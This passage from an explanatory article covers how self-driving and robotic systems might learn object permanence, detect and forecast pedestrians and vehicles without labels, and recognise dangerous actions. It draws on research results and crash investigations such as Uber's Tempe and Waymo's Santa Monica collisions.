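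Uber fixed the fault without using a learned expectation. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's engineers changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed. They also removed the one-second wait and let the car brake to soften an impact. Uber replayed the sensor data through a version from September 2018 and reported that the software identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than four seconds left. Uber ran the test itself and had made other changes, so the result does not show how much difference keeping the past positions made.

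### Teaching a tracker about hidden objects

A tracker can easily keep its record of an object when the label changes, because the sensors still detect where the object is. When someone walks behind a van, the tracker gets no new positions. Most trackers find objects in each frame separately and then link the ones that overlap or look alike, so they have nothing to link while an object is out of sight. Trackers traditionally assume that the hidden object keeps moving at its last speed. This works badly in driving video because the car's own movement shifts everything in the picture.

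In *Learning Object Permanence from Video*, Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues (2020) trained a network called OPNet to place a box around a hidden object, given the boxes around visible ones. Training required the hidden object's true position, which the researchers knew because they used computer-generated scenes, called LA-CATER. In these scenes, a golden ball rolls behind other shapes, or a cone covers it and sometimes carries it away. On a real road, the position of a pedestrian hidden behind a van is hard to label.

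The true positions of hidden objects may not be the best training targets. If a person behind a sign could have stopped, turned or walked on, no model can determine which she did, and penalising it for every wrong guess does little to improve it. PermaTrack, a tracker from 2021, learned from simulated driving scenes in which its designers replaced the true positions of hidden objects with positions calculated by assuming constant speed. This made training easier, but the tracker often failed when an object changed speed while out of sight.

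Tokmakov, Jabri and colleagues (2022), in *Object Permanence Emerges in a Random Walk along Memory*, found a way to train without any positions for hidden objects. Their method works like this:

1. A network processes the video frame by frame and updates a memory, which is a grid with a list of numbers for each part of the picture. The memory carries over from frame to frame, so it can hold information about things the camera no longer shows.
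2. The program compares each cell of the grid with nearby cells in the next frame. It turns the similarities into the probability that an object in one cell will move to another.
3. It starts with all the probability on the cell where the object is visible, and then applies these moves frame after frame. The probability spreads out over the places the object could have reached.
4. While the object is out of sight, the program does not correct the model. When the object reappears, the program checks how much probability had reached the right cell and adjusts the network to increase it.

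In symbols, the probability of moving from cell $i$ to cell $j$, and the new distribution over cells, are

$$A_t(i,j) = \frac{e^{q_i^t \cdot q_j^{t+1}/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{q_i^t \cdot q_l^{t+1}/\tau}}, \qquad X_{t+1} = X_t A_t$$

Here $q_i^t$ is the list of numbers for cell $i$ at time $t$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the probability is concentrated on the best match. When the object reappears in cell $p$, the error is $-\log X_t(p)$. This is 0.69 if half the probability had reached that cell and 0.11 if 90 percent had.

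Any path that ends in the right place can have a low error, so the model can assign probability to several paths. In one simulated scene, a car begins to turn right just as an ambulance blocks it from view. The model gives some probability to the car going straight and some to it finishing the turn. This avoids averaging the possible outcomes, which produced half-bright balls in early video prediction.

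Tokmakov and colleagues call their method self-supervised, but it needs no labels only for the time an object is hidden. People still have to draw boxes around the visible objects and match each object that reappears to the one that disappeared.

On LA-CATER, the researchers measured how much the predicted box overlapped the true one, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Where the ball is | Random walk, fixed camera | OPNet, fixed camera | Random walk, moving camera | OPNet, moving camera |
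|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind another object | 79.3 | 78.9 | 62.5 | 69.3 |
| Under a still cone | 82.2 | 76.8 | 55.1 | 40.0 |
| Under a moving cone | 63.3 | 56.0 | 51.8 | 30.8 |

OPNet was trained on the true positions of hidden objects, but the random walk still beat it in all but one situation. The exception was when the camera moved and the ball was simply behind something, which is the situation most like a pedestrian behind a van.

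The researchers also tested their tracker on KITTI, a collection of video from real city streets. It scored 64.0 out of 100 for following people, compared with 56.3 for PermaTrack and 51.6 for CenterTrack, a similar tracker trained only on visible objects. For cars, the scores were 87.5, 84.7 and 77.2, in the same order. KITTI has labels only for what is visible, so a tracker scores higher for picking up the same person again, but where it placed her while she was hidden does not affect the score. On the simulated driving scenes, the researchers trained another version using the true positions of hidden objects. It scored 71.1, slightly below the 72.0 of the version trained without them.

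### Removing the remaining labels

*iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, October 2026) removed the labels for visible objects as well. It builds on SlotContrast, a 2025 model whose slots tend to switch to something else when their object goes out of sight.

iSEE prevents this by comparing how strongly the slot matches the picture now with its strongest match so far:

$$\hat{e}_t = \frac{e_t}{\max_{t' < t} e_{t'}}$$

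Here $e_t$ is the slot's average share of the patches it matches best. The program also computes this ratio for just the area around the object's last position, and when that local ratio falls below a threshold, it stops updating the slot's record of what the object looks like. It resumes once the ratio for the whole picture rises above a higher threshold. In the meantime, a random walk like Tokmakov's updates the slot's record of where the object is. The walk is learned only from the places where objects reappeared.

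With a fixed camera on LA-CATER, iSEE returned the ball to its own slot after 86 percent of disappearances, compared with 32 percent for SlotContrast. iSEE scored 80.9 for locating the hidden ball, close to the 85.0 of Tokmakov's label-trained tracker. Loci-Looped did much worse on these scenes than in its designers' own test. After gaps of more than about four seconds, the ball returned to its original slot only 25 percent of the time.

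The results with a moving camera are less encouraging for vehicles. When the ball was behind another object, iSEE scored 54.4 for its position, while the label-trained tracker scored 83.2. Leaving the prediction at the ball's last visible position scored 51.4, so the walk added very little. On KITTI, where all the gaps were shorter than about two seconds, iSEE returned cars to their original slots after 48.4 percent of gaps, compared with 29.0 percent for SlotContrast and 87.1 percent for the label-trained tracker. Paudel and colleagues did not report this test for pedestrians, who are smaller and change direction more easily.

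iSEE also can't follow an object that had no slot of its own before it disappeared, and a slot sometimes switches to another object that looks similar. Outside a school, where several children may be the same height and wearing the same uniform, that could matter a good deal. For now, a manufacturer that wanted to follow hidden pedestrians would do better to pay for the labels.

### Someone the car has never seen

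Even a perfect tracker can't keep track of a person it hasn't yet detected. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The collision happened at about 8:30 a.m., and the car was empty after dropping off a passenger in front of the school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

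Waymo said the car detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" from behind the SUV (Education Week, 2026). The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had at 14 mph.

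These are the company's figures, and they compare reactions to a child who is already in the road. They don't show whether a careful human would have been driving at 17 mph there. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining a question closer to that one. Its investigators want to know whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, and whether it kept to the speed limit. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the inquiry on 28 January, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

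Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports that the collision happened about 40 feet beyond the point where the speed limit rises from 15 to 25 mph, so 17 mph was apparently legal there. The article also reports that the car's system responded within its programmed capabilities, but the NTSB has not cleared the company. Its preliminary findings, published on 3 March, name no probable cause, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing.

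If Waymo's account is right, object permanence would not have helped in Santa Monica, because the car had not seen the child earlier. When a car sees a child walk behind a van, a good tracker can use her last position and speed to estimate where she might come out. In Santa Monica, the car would instead have needed to expect that double-parked cars outside a school in the morning quite often have children behind them. A model might learn this from the unlabelled video that passing cars record. The car would then have to slow down in response.

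Tests of object permanence do not measure this kind of expectation, and some reward nearly the opposite. In the paired videos that Piloto and colleagues used for PLATO, a ball that comes out from behind a screen when none went in is an impossible event. On a street, the equivalent is ordinary, because someone may have gone behind the SUV before the car arrived. A model that learned from such videos that nothing comes out unless it was seen going in would be badly prepared for a child stepping out from behind a vehicle.

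A few seconds after a child walks behind a van, she could be at either end of it, crouching beside it or back on the pavement, so her last known speed is little help in locating her. Tokmakov's tracker drops an object once the most likely grid cell has too little probability. That is reasonable for a program that matches bounding boxes, but a car should not stop planning for the child for that reason. If the probability is spread evenly over 50 cells, each has only 2 percent, even though she is certain to be in one of them.

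## How can a system learn that pedestrians and cars behave differently?

Where a hidden child could come out depends on how fast she can move and how sharply she can turn, and those limits are very different for a car. Suppose a pedestrian can reach 2.5 metres per second. One second from now she could be up to 2.5 metres away in any direction, because people can stop, turn round or step sideways almost at once. A car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 31 mph) will be about 14 metres further along the road. If it can accelerate sideways at 3 metres per second squared, it will have moved to one side by at most

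$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 1^2 = 1.5 \text{ metres}$$

Applying a car's limits to a person could be dangerous. Someone walking beside the kerb at 1.4 metres per second is going about as fast as a car moving slowly through a car park. At that speed, a car turning as tightly as most cars can would move only about 0.2 metres sideways in a second. A system that treated the pedestrian as a slow car would therefore rule out a step into the road. Uber's software made a similar mistake in Tempe by assuming that anything it classed as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

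A system can learn the difference from unlabelled recordings by finding the things that move, sorting them into kinds, and learning how each kind moves, though some newer systems skip the sorting.

### Finding the things that can move

A building is in the same place every time a car drives past, and a pedestrian usually isn't. MODEST, a system that You, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Detect Mobile Objects from LiDAR Scans Without Labels*, described, uses this to find movable objects in lidar recordings from several drives along the same street. For each lidar point $q$, a program counts how many points each drive recorded close to that spot. If $N_t$ is the count for drive $t$, and there were $T$ drives, the program calculates

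$$P_t = \frac{N_t}{\sum_{t'} N_{t'}}, \qquad \tau(q) = \frac{-\sum_t P_t \log P_t}{\log T}$$

The result, $\tau$, is a persistence score between 0 and 1. If four drives each recorded 10 points near a spot, the score is 1, and the spot is probably part of a wall. If one drive recorded 12 points there and the other three recorded none, the score is 0, and something was probably passing through. The program groups neighbouring points with low scores and draws a box around each group. It then throws out boxes that are underground, floating in the air or far too big.

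This method misses many objects. A car that stayed parked through every drive looks like part of the street, and so might the people at a bus stop where somebody is always waiting. MODEST recovers many of these objects through *self-training*. It trains a detector on the first set of boxes, uses that detector to draw a better set, and trains a new detector on those. The errors in the first boxes are inconsistent, since a parked car missed on one street resembles moving cars found on others, and a neural network tends to learn the consistent pattern. The later detectors also work on streets that the car has driven down only once.

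After 40 rounds, MODEST came fairly close to a detector trained on human labels for the same collection of recordings, from Lyft. This is the percentage of labelled objects for which each detector drew a roughly matching box:

| | Cars | Trucks and buses | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODEST | 81.4 | 46.4 | 42.1 | 62.9 |
| Trained on labels | 83.6 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 67.5 |

These figures don't count false alarms, so they make both detectors look better than they are. The repeated drives contributed a lot. Without the persistence score, a version of MODEST found only 0.5 percent of pedestrians after 10 rounds of self-training, while the version that used the score found 42.5 percent.

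A system can also look for movement within a single drive, which removes the need to revisit each street. It first corrects for the car's own movement, so that a wall stays in the same place from one lidar scan to the next. In a tenth of a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second shifts by 14 centimetres, and a car at 14 metres per second by 1.4 metres. In *UNION*, Lentsch, Caesar and Gavrila (2024) combined 15 scans, grouped nearby points into objects, and worked out how far each object had moved between scans. They counted an object as moving if its speed was at least 0.5 metres per second.

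A system that looks for movement within one drive can find someone crossing the road but not someone waiting to cross. If engineers train a detector only on what was moving, the training penalises it for detecting standing pedestrians and parked cars. Lentsch and colleagues thought this inconsistency held back earlier systems, which had tried to repair it afterwards by self-training, so they used cameras instead.

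### Sorting them into kinds

A parked car looks much like a moving one. UNION matches each object's lidar points to places in the camera image and averages the features at those places, which come from DINOv2, an image network trained by self-supervised learning. It then sorts all the objects into 20 groups by appearance and keeps every group in which at least 5 percent of the objects were moving. This keeps parked cars, because they share a group with moving cars, and removes most trees and buildings.

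Grouping lidar clusters by appearance improved detection far more than correcting them for motion. On nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, a detector trained on every cluster scored 13.8 for finding movable objects of any kind. The score is average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, with 100 for a perfect result. Correcting the clusters for motion raised it to 14.2, and grouping them by appearance raised it to 39.5. With DINOv2 replaced by I-JEPA, a still-image model that LeCun co-designed, the score was 26.8. I-JEPA could take only small square images, so this result is weak evidence about which kind of training is better.

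UNION separates kinds of road user by sorting the objects it has kept into a few further groups, again by appearance. A person supplies one example picture each of a vehicle, a pedestrian and a cyclist to name the groups. Sorting by box size instead worked slightly better for vehicles (35.2 against 31.0) but much worse for pedestrians (3.7 against 44.2), probably because lidar often captures only part of an object, and part of a car can be the size of a person.

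None of this sorts objects by how they behave. UNION groups objects by appearance and uses motion to select which groups to keep. This is usually good enough, because things that look alike tend to move alike. Someone on an electric scooter is an exception, because she looks like a pedestrian but travels at the speed of a cyclist.

### How close label-free detection has come

Two recent systems do considerably better than UNION. *OpenBox*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OpenBox*, fits boxes differently to parked vehicles, moving vehicles and things that change shape, such as people. SPL, which He, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Unified Unsupervised and Sparsely-Supervised 3D Object Detection*, introduced, also makes use of distant objects that have too few lidar points for a reliable box. These are average precision scores on nuScenes, next to those of detectors that Lentsch and colleagues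 trained on human labels:

| Training | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNION (2024) | 31.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| OpenBox (2025) | 40.9 | 62.7 | 5.2 |
| SPL (2026) | 48.1 | 59.3 | 7.2 |
| 1 percent of the labels | 39.3 | 31.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 percent of the labels | 65.3 | 57.6 | 14.9 |
| All the labels | 75.4 | 74.2 | 45.9 |

Both recent systems scored slightly higher on pedestrians than a detector trained on a tenth of the labels, but far lower on vehicles and especially cyclists. The comparison is rough because the research groups trained their detectors differently. For instance, a detector of the same type trained on all the labels scored 83.5 for pedestrians in He and colleagues' comparison, rather than 74.2.

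The gap with systems trained on human labels also grows when the boxes have to be more accurate. This matters because a car planning to pass close to a pedestrian needs to know quite precisely where she is. On recordings from Waymo, the best version of OpenBox scored 55.7 for pedestrians when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 30 percent, and 37.8 when it had to overlap by at least 50 percent. Training on human labels gave 87.3 and 77.9.

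The two newer systems, SPL and OpenBox, depend indirectly on human labels. SPL gets the names and outlines of objects from YOLOv12, a ready-made image detector. OpenBox gets them from Grounding DINO and SAM 2, which find and outline whatever a user names in words, and it gets the usual size of each kind of object from ChatGPT. People labelled or captioned the pictures used to train such models. *VESPA* (2025) likewise labels lidar data with the help of a model trained on pictures and text. Nobody had to label the driving recordings, but much of the progress since UNION has come from labels that people made for other purposes. Using those labels is a good way to build a detector, but it doesn't show that a machine can learn what a pedestrian is by watching traffic.

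A manufacturer could also label only some of its data. He and colleagues trained SPL on KITTI with one labelled object in each of a tenth of the scenes, or about 2 percent of the labels. It scored 63.2 for pedestrians and 73.0 for cyclists, about the same as a standard detector trained on every label (63.0 and 72.5), though a little worse for cars. On nuScenes, a tenth of the labels was not enough for the less common kinds of object. SPL scored 70.5 for pedestrians, compared with 83.5 for full labelling, but 0.0 for bicycles, compared with 35.4.

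### Forecasting several futures at once

Once a system has found a pedestrian, it has to predict where she will go, and one prediction is rarely enough. Suppose someone at the kerb has a 60 percent chance of staying there and a 40 percent chance of walking into the road at 1.4 metres per second. In two seconds she will be either at the kerb or 2.8 metres into the road. A model that predicts only one position will either average the two and put her 1.1 metres into the road, or leave out the possibility that she walks into the road, where the car might hit her. Many forecasting systems therefore predict several paths for each object and give each path a probability.

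Agro, Sykora and colleagues (2024), in *UnO*, from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, avoided separate objects and paths altogether. Their model predicts whether any given point in space will be occupied at a given moment, and it learns this from raw lidar recordings:

1. A lidar pulse leaves the car, hits a surface and returns. The program marks the line between the sensor and the surface as free, and the 10 centimetres just behind the surface as occupied. It leaves everything further back unmarked, because the pulse did not get there.
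2. The model receives five past scans, taken 0.6 seconds apart. The program then picks points from the scans that followed, each with a position and a time.
3. For each point, the model outputs a number between 0 (free) and 1 (occupied), and the program compares it with the mark.

If $f(q)$ is the model's output for point $q$, and $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ are the occupied and free points, training minimises

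$$-\frac{1}{|Q^+| + |Q^-|}\left(\sum_{q \in Q^+} \log f(q) + \sum_{q \in Q^-} \log\big(1 - f(q)\big)\right)$$

This makes averaging, which blurred the early video predictions, useful. If people in similar recordings stepped onto a spot four times out of ten, the output with the lowest error for that spot is 0.4, which is the chance that someone will be standing there. Agro and colleagues' model learned to spread its forecast over both possibilities when a pedestrian might stay on the pavement or cross, and when a car might or might not change lane.

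The model overestimates how often places are occupied, because the program picks equal numbers of free and occupied points for training even though most of the space a lidar pulse passes through is free. Engineers would have to correct the model's outputs before using them as probabilities. But when Agro and colleagues sampled evenly along each pulse instead, and then trained the model further on a few labels, its score for predicting vehicles dropped from 52.3 to 43.6.

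An occupancy forecast also treats each point separately. If two spots each have a 50 percent chance of being occupied, the forecast doesn't show whether there is one pedestrian who will go to one of them or two pedestrians who move independently. The difference may not matter if the car plans to avoid both spots.

Researchers often test such models by how well they predict the next lidar scans. Most lidar points land on roads and buildings, so a model can do well on this test while predicting people badly. Agro and colleagues therefore also took boxes that people had drawn around road users and measured how much of the space inside them each model predicted to be occupied. They compared the models at the same precision, so that none could score higher by predicting that everything was occupied. UnO did better than 4D-Occ, an earlier label-free model, for almost every class of object, with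 large gains for strollers and cyclists.

UnO's newest successor, *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), adds cameras and radar. On the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, its average error in predicting the distance to a future lidar point was 1.82 metres, compared with 2.24 for UnO and 2.11 for DIO, a model from 2025. TriO was slightly worse than both on another measure, which covers only the area near the car. Zhu and Choromanska (2026), in *Self-Supervised JEPA-based World Models for LiDAR Occupancy Completion and Forecasting*, followed LeCun's proposal more closely. They trained a lidar model to predict representations and found that this improved its occupancy forecasts. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept.

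Radar helps TriO learn how fast things are moving because it measures speed directly, though only towards or away from the sensor. Someone walking straight across the car's path has almost no speed in either direction, so radar gives little information about how fast she is crossing. To estimate that, the model has to rely on what it learned from people moving at other angles and on changes from one scan to the next.

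Occupancy models can learn the names of things later from a small number of labels. With about 100 labelled examples, TriO forecast vehicles about as well as the strongest competing models did with 10,000. This test and the equivalent test of UnO covered only vehicles, so neither shows that so few labels would be enough for pedestrians, who vary more in how they move and return fewer lidar points.

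### Rare kinds and mismatched groups

Methods that learn from frequency have trouble with rare objects. Suppose UNION puts 30 wheelchair users, all moving, into a group with 970 litter bins and street signs. Only 3 percent of the group is moving, so UNION discards it under its 5 percent rule, and the detector learns from those recordings that wheelchair users are part of the background. Lentsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard rare movable objects in this way. Using more groups might keep wheelchair users separate, but when the researchers sorted movable objects into 20 kinds instead of five, the pedestrian score fell from 44.2 to 31.9.

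Grouping by appearance will probably put children and adults together because they look similar, which is fine for detection. But a forecast learned from the whole group will mostly reflect how adults walk, and a child is more likely to run into the road. UNION, OpenBox and SPL report one score for pedestrians of all ages, so a system could score well overall but poorly on children. Lee and colleagues show pictures in which OpenBox has drawn boxes around strollers and dogs, but they don't report how often it misses them.

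A group that seems sensible can still be the wrong one for safety, as with cyclists. OpenBox searches for them with the word "bicycle", and Lee and colleagues found that the resulting boxes were often too small to enclose the whole cyclist. SPL removes the boxes of stationary cyclists from its training data so that parked bicycles don't count as people. This also removes the box of a cyclist waiting at a junction, perhaps right beside a lorry that is about to turn. Human labellers make mistakes too, but someone can tell them to label waiting cyclists.

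### Does a car need categories at all?

Sykora and colleagues propose replacing the list of categories with a simpler distinction, between things that would block the car's path and surfaces it could drive over. TriO learns this distinction mostly from shape. One program fits a ground surface to the lidar points and measures how far each point rises above it. Another estimates depth and the slope of surfaces from camera pictures, which helps with low objects that lidar hardly registers. (The second program relies on an existing depth model, whose training involved some human annotation.)

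The researchers tested this approach on Spotting the Unexpected, a collection of recordings with odd things in the road, including a chair, a ball, a bookbag and two pigeons. TriO's labels covered 79.9 percent of the obstacles. Programs that search for objects by name covered at most 59.5 percent, even when told exactly what was in the road. The advantage shrank when the researchers trained complete models on each set of labels, using other recordings. TriO then found 71.3 percent of the obstacles, compared with 68.8 percent for the best model trained on labels from a search by name, and it raised fewer false alarms.

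This is a strong argument against making detection depend on a list of named object types. No list will include everything that can end up on a road, and a car can steer round a bookbag without identifying it.

Forecasting how an object will move is harder without distinguishing between kinds of objects. A driver expects pigeons to fly away, a chair to stay where it is, and a child to run after a ball. The pigeons, chair and ball all block the path, but they call for different driving. To learn this, a model needs a representation that distinguishes them and enough recordings of what each does next, but it doesn't need the words "pigeon" and "chair". UnO already predicts different movements for cars and pedestrians without names for either. There are too few recordings of rare objects, and Sykora and colleagues say that forecasting how such objects move is an understudied problem. Their test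 with the pigeons and the chair measured only whether TriO could find them.

Names also help the people who check the system. An engineer who wants to know how often a car fails to detect wheelchair users needs recordings in which someone has marked the wheelchair users. Even Agro and colleagues needed human labels to show that their label-free model was better at predicting cyclists. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes label-free occupancy models as less accurate than those trained with labels. It calls for researchers to connect them to planners and find out whether they make driving safer or only save on labelling.

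### People who do something unusual

People sometimes behave unlike others in their category, and better categories would not solve this problem. If one pedestrian in 1,000 steps off a certain kerb without looking, a well-trained model will estimate the chance at 0.1 percent. That estimate is correct, but a fleet of cars that passes 100,000 pedestrians a day at such kerbs would still meet about 100 who step out without looking.

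The limits from the one-second example cover many of these cases because they don't depend on what people usually do. But driving within them is hard. Someone standing on the pavement a metre from the traffic could be in the lane within a second, so a car that avoided every place she could reach would never get past her. The limits also depend on choosing the right top speed. A child can run much faster than 2.5 metres per second, so a limit that fits most adults would be too small for a running child.

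A learned forecast lets a car drive past people on the pavement by assigning each of them a low probability of stepping out, including anyone who then does. Improving the model's average accuracy may do very little to protect that person, since nearly all of the average comes from people who stay where they are.

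## How can a system learn that an action is dangerous without having the accident?

A machine can predict what people and cars will do next without rating any of it as good or bad. Correctly predicting the fall from LeCun's cliff road, for example, wouldn't make the machine avoid it. Surprise wouldn't identify the danger either, because a perfectly predicted fall produces none and a harmless paper bag tumbling in the wind may produce a lot. A machine that chose its actions to keep surprise low might even favour driving off the cliff, since a wreck lying still at the bottom is very easy to predict.

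To recognise a dangerous action, a machine has to predict where the action leads and have a cost for ending up there. It can then look for the series of actions whose rollout minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)$$

where $C$ is the cost and $s_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps. Unlabelled recordings can teach a machine much of the world model. They don't contain values of $C$, which have to come from somewhere else.

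### Adding actions to a video model

V-JEPA 2 does not take actions as input. For the robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC ("action-conditioned"), Assran and colleagues kept the video encoder fixed and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on the roughly 62 hours of robot video mentioned earlier. The video shows a table-top arm that people steered by remote control.

An action is the change from one frame to the next in seven logged numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its orientation and one for its gripper. The predictor learns to predict the representation of the next frame from the current representation, the hand's position and an action. It also learns to predict a second step from its own first prediction, as it must in a rollout. The recordings include failures, and nobody labelled the task or whether the arm completed it.

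The robot then plans like this:

1. A person supplies a picture of the finished task, such as a cup standing in the right place, and the encoder turns it into a representation $z_g$.
2. The program draws 800 random actions, and the predictor imagines the result of each.
3. The program scores each action $a$ by how far the imagined result is from the goal:

$$\text{cost}(a) = \lVert P(a; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

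Here $s$ is the current position of the hand, $z$ is the representation of the current picture and $P$ is the predictor.
4. It draws new actions similar to the best ones and scores those, for 10 rounds in all.
5. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and starts again. Planning each action takes about 16 seconds.

Assran and colleagues tested this on arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with 10 trials of each task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recorded robot movements. These are the average success rates:

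| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

That is a good result for so little robot data, though for the pick-and-place tasks people also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

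The results count completed tasks, but not how often the arm knocked something over, pressed too hard or came close to a person. The score used to choose plans doesn't include any of these either. A person's hand on the table would count against a plan only if it made the predicted picture look less like the goal picture, as a stray sheet of paper might. *World Models* (2026), a survey, accurately describes V-JEPA 2-AC as planning without any task-specific training or reward, but the goal picture serves much the same purpose as a reward, and it shows only what to achieve. The experiment supports LeCun's claim that a machine can learn to predict the results of its actions after mostly watching, but it doesn't test whether the machine would reject a harmful action.

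### Why watching people can mislead

The robot arm's recordings included its movements. A manufacturer could collect something similar for driving by recording the steering wheel and pedals of ordinary cars, but the model might then learn the wrong lesson about what those controls do. Suppose drivers pass a certain junction 10,000 times, and on 100 of those occasions there is a hazard that the camera does not show:

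| Situation | Times | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, driver brakes hard | 90 | 9 |
| Hazard, driver does not brake hard | 10 | 8 |
| No hazard, driver brakes hard | 10 | 0 |
| No hazard, driver does not brake hard | 9,890 | 0 |

When there is a hazard, hard braking cuts the chance of a crash from 80 percent to 10 percent. A model that cannot detect the hazard can learn only from the totals, in which drivers crashed 9 times out of 100 when they braked hard and 8 times out of 9,900 when they didn't. Braking therefore appears to make a crash about 110 times as likely.

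Statisticians distinguish the chance of a crash when a driver brakes, $P(\text{crash} \mid \text{brake})$, from the chance if she were made to brake regardless of the situation, $P(\text{crash} \mid do(\text{brake}))$. In this example the first is 9 percent. The second is 0.1 percent, assuming that the hazards drivers braked for were no different from those they didn't brake for. A planner needs the second number because it decides whether the car brakes.

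A model can learn which actions are dangerous by comparing similar situations, and this mostly works if the camera shows the hazard. But drivers often act on things a forward-facing camera misses, such as a siren, a car in the mirror or the knowledge that a school lets out at three. Their caution can also hide the danger. If everyone slows down outside the school, the recordings show car after car passing safely, and a model may learn that the street is safe at any speed.

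Choosing actions at random removes this bias, because the choice then doesn't depend on hidden hazards. A small robot or a simulated car can do this safely, but a real car in traffic can't. Engineers could still let a car try out its brakes and steering in an empty car park and learn how it responds at little risk, but they wouldn't learn how a cyclist reacts when the car cuts in front of her.

Recordings also contain few of the actions that matter most. Drivers don't normally turn off cliffs, so when a planner evaluates that action, the world model has to predict the result without any examples. Assran and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because large movements were relatively unlike their training data. They limited each action to about 13 centimetres, which only makes a robot arm slower. But if a car's planner were limited to what drivers normally do, it might exclude an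 emergency swerve the car needs.

### Letting the robot crash

When crashes are inexpensive, a robot can learn from real ones. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, built a drone that flew in random straight lines until it hit something. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor places, over 40 hours of flying. They objected to learning from human pilots because people don't crash drones into avoidable obstacles, so those pilots' flights contain no examples of what to avoid.

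The drone's accelerometer detected the moment of each collision. A program then marked the camera pictures from the start of each flight as safe and those from just before the collision as unsafe. A network learned to tell them apart. To steer, the drone gave the network the whole picture and its left and right parts, and turned towards the side that looked safer.

In tests in six places, the drone's average distance before hitting something ranged from 22 to 115 metres. That was roughly two to nine times as far as a drone that steered by estimating distances from the same camera. Human pilots, who could see only the camera's picture, flew further in four of the places, but the drone flew further in the other two, a hallway with and without chairs. Two of the six places had also appeared in the drone's training data.

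Nobody labelled the crashes by hand, but the method still relied on some human labelling because the network had first learned to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The drone's protective hull was cheap and easy to replace, so its designers could ignore the cost of a crash during training. They could not do that if a crash might injure a pedestrian.

Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *BADGR*, came closer to LeCun's design, because their robot predicted the results of a whole series of actions. It was a 17-kilogram wheeled machine that drove around semi-randomly for 42 hours. Its sensors supplied the labels for collisions, bumpy ground and position, and a network learned to predict all three from a camera picture and a list of planned actions. The researchers then wrote the cost themselves. Turning their reward into a cost by reversing its sign gives

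$$\text{cost} = \sum_t \left(c_t + \alpha_p\, p_t + \alpha_b\, b_t\right)$$

where $c_t$ is the predicted collision, $p_t$ measures how far the robot is heading away from its goal, $b_t$ is the predicted bumpiness, and the two $\alpha$s set how much the last two matter. If the network predicted a collision, all three terms took their highest value, so a smooth ride towards the goal could never make up for a crash.

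One experiment with BADGR shows the difference between predicting an outcome and evaluating it. With the full cost function, the robot reached its goal in all 25 runs on a built-up site, with an average bumpiness of 8.7. When the researchers removed the bumpiness term, it still reached the goal every time, but the average bumpiness rose to 15.0. The robot had learned in both cases that grass is bumpier than paving, but it acted on this only when the cost function included bumpiness.

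Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes that "experiencing these events, even undesirable events such as colliding, is acceptable". The robot can learn only about events it has had and can measure, the limitation LeCun wants to overcome. Some of what it learned carried over to new places, but in one new area the robot collided on every run until it had collected three more hours of data there. The researchers did not test it around moving people or cars.

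On the built-up site, the robot avoided some of the damage by recording a collision when its lidar measured an obstacle close by, so it did not have to hit anything. A system can therefore learn from a near miss instead of an accident, if a sensor or a person can recognise the near miss.

### Learning from other people's accidents

Cars crash every day and dashboard cameras record some of the crashes, so researchers don't have to stage them to collect examples. Nexar, which makes such cameras, has published a collection of 1,500 clips. Half show ordinary driving, and the rest show 400 collisions and 350 near-collisions. The near-collisions are useful because without them a model might learn that a situation was safe when the driver had only just managed to brake.

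Engineers can use such clips to teach a video model to recognise danger after it has trained on unlabelled data, and they may not need many. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) describes adapting a video model with only 316 of Nexar's clips. (Some safety filters learn from labelled failures in a similar way.) But a model can more easily learn a shortcut from a small collection. If a crash always came near the end of its clip, the model could learn to recognise the end instead of the danger. The researchers therefore gave the ordinary clips an invented crash time too.

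Nexar's own system uses far more labels. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes BADAS-2.0, which starts from V-JEPA 2. It takes about two seconds of video, adds a prediction of the scene one second later, and outputs the probability that the car with the camera will be in a collision. An earlier version searched millions of unlabelled drives for clips that looked risky, and professional annotators checked every clip before it went into the training data. The resulting dataset has 178,500 labelled videos, including 24,100 of the crashes and other events the system has to predict and 34,900 of hard braking.

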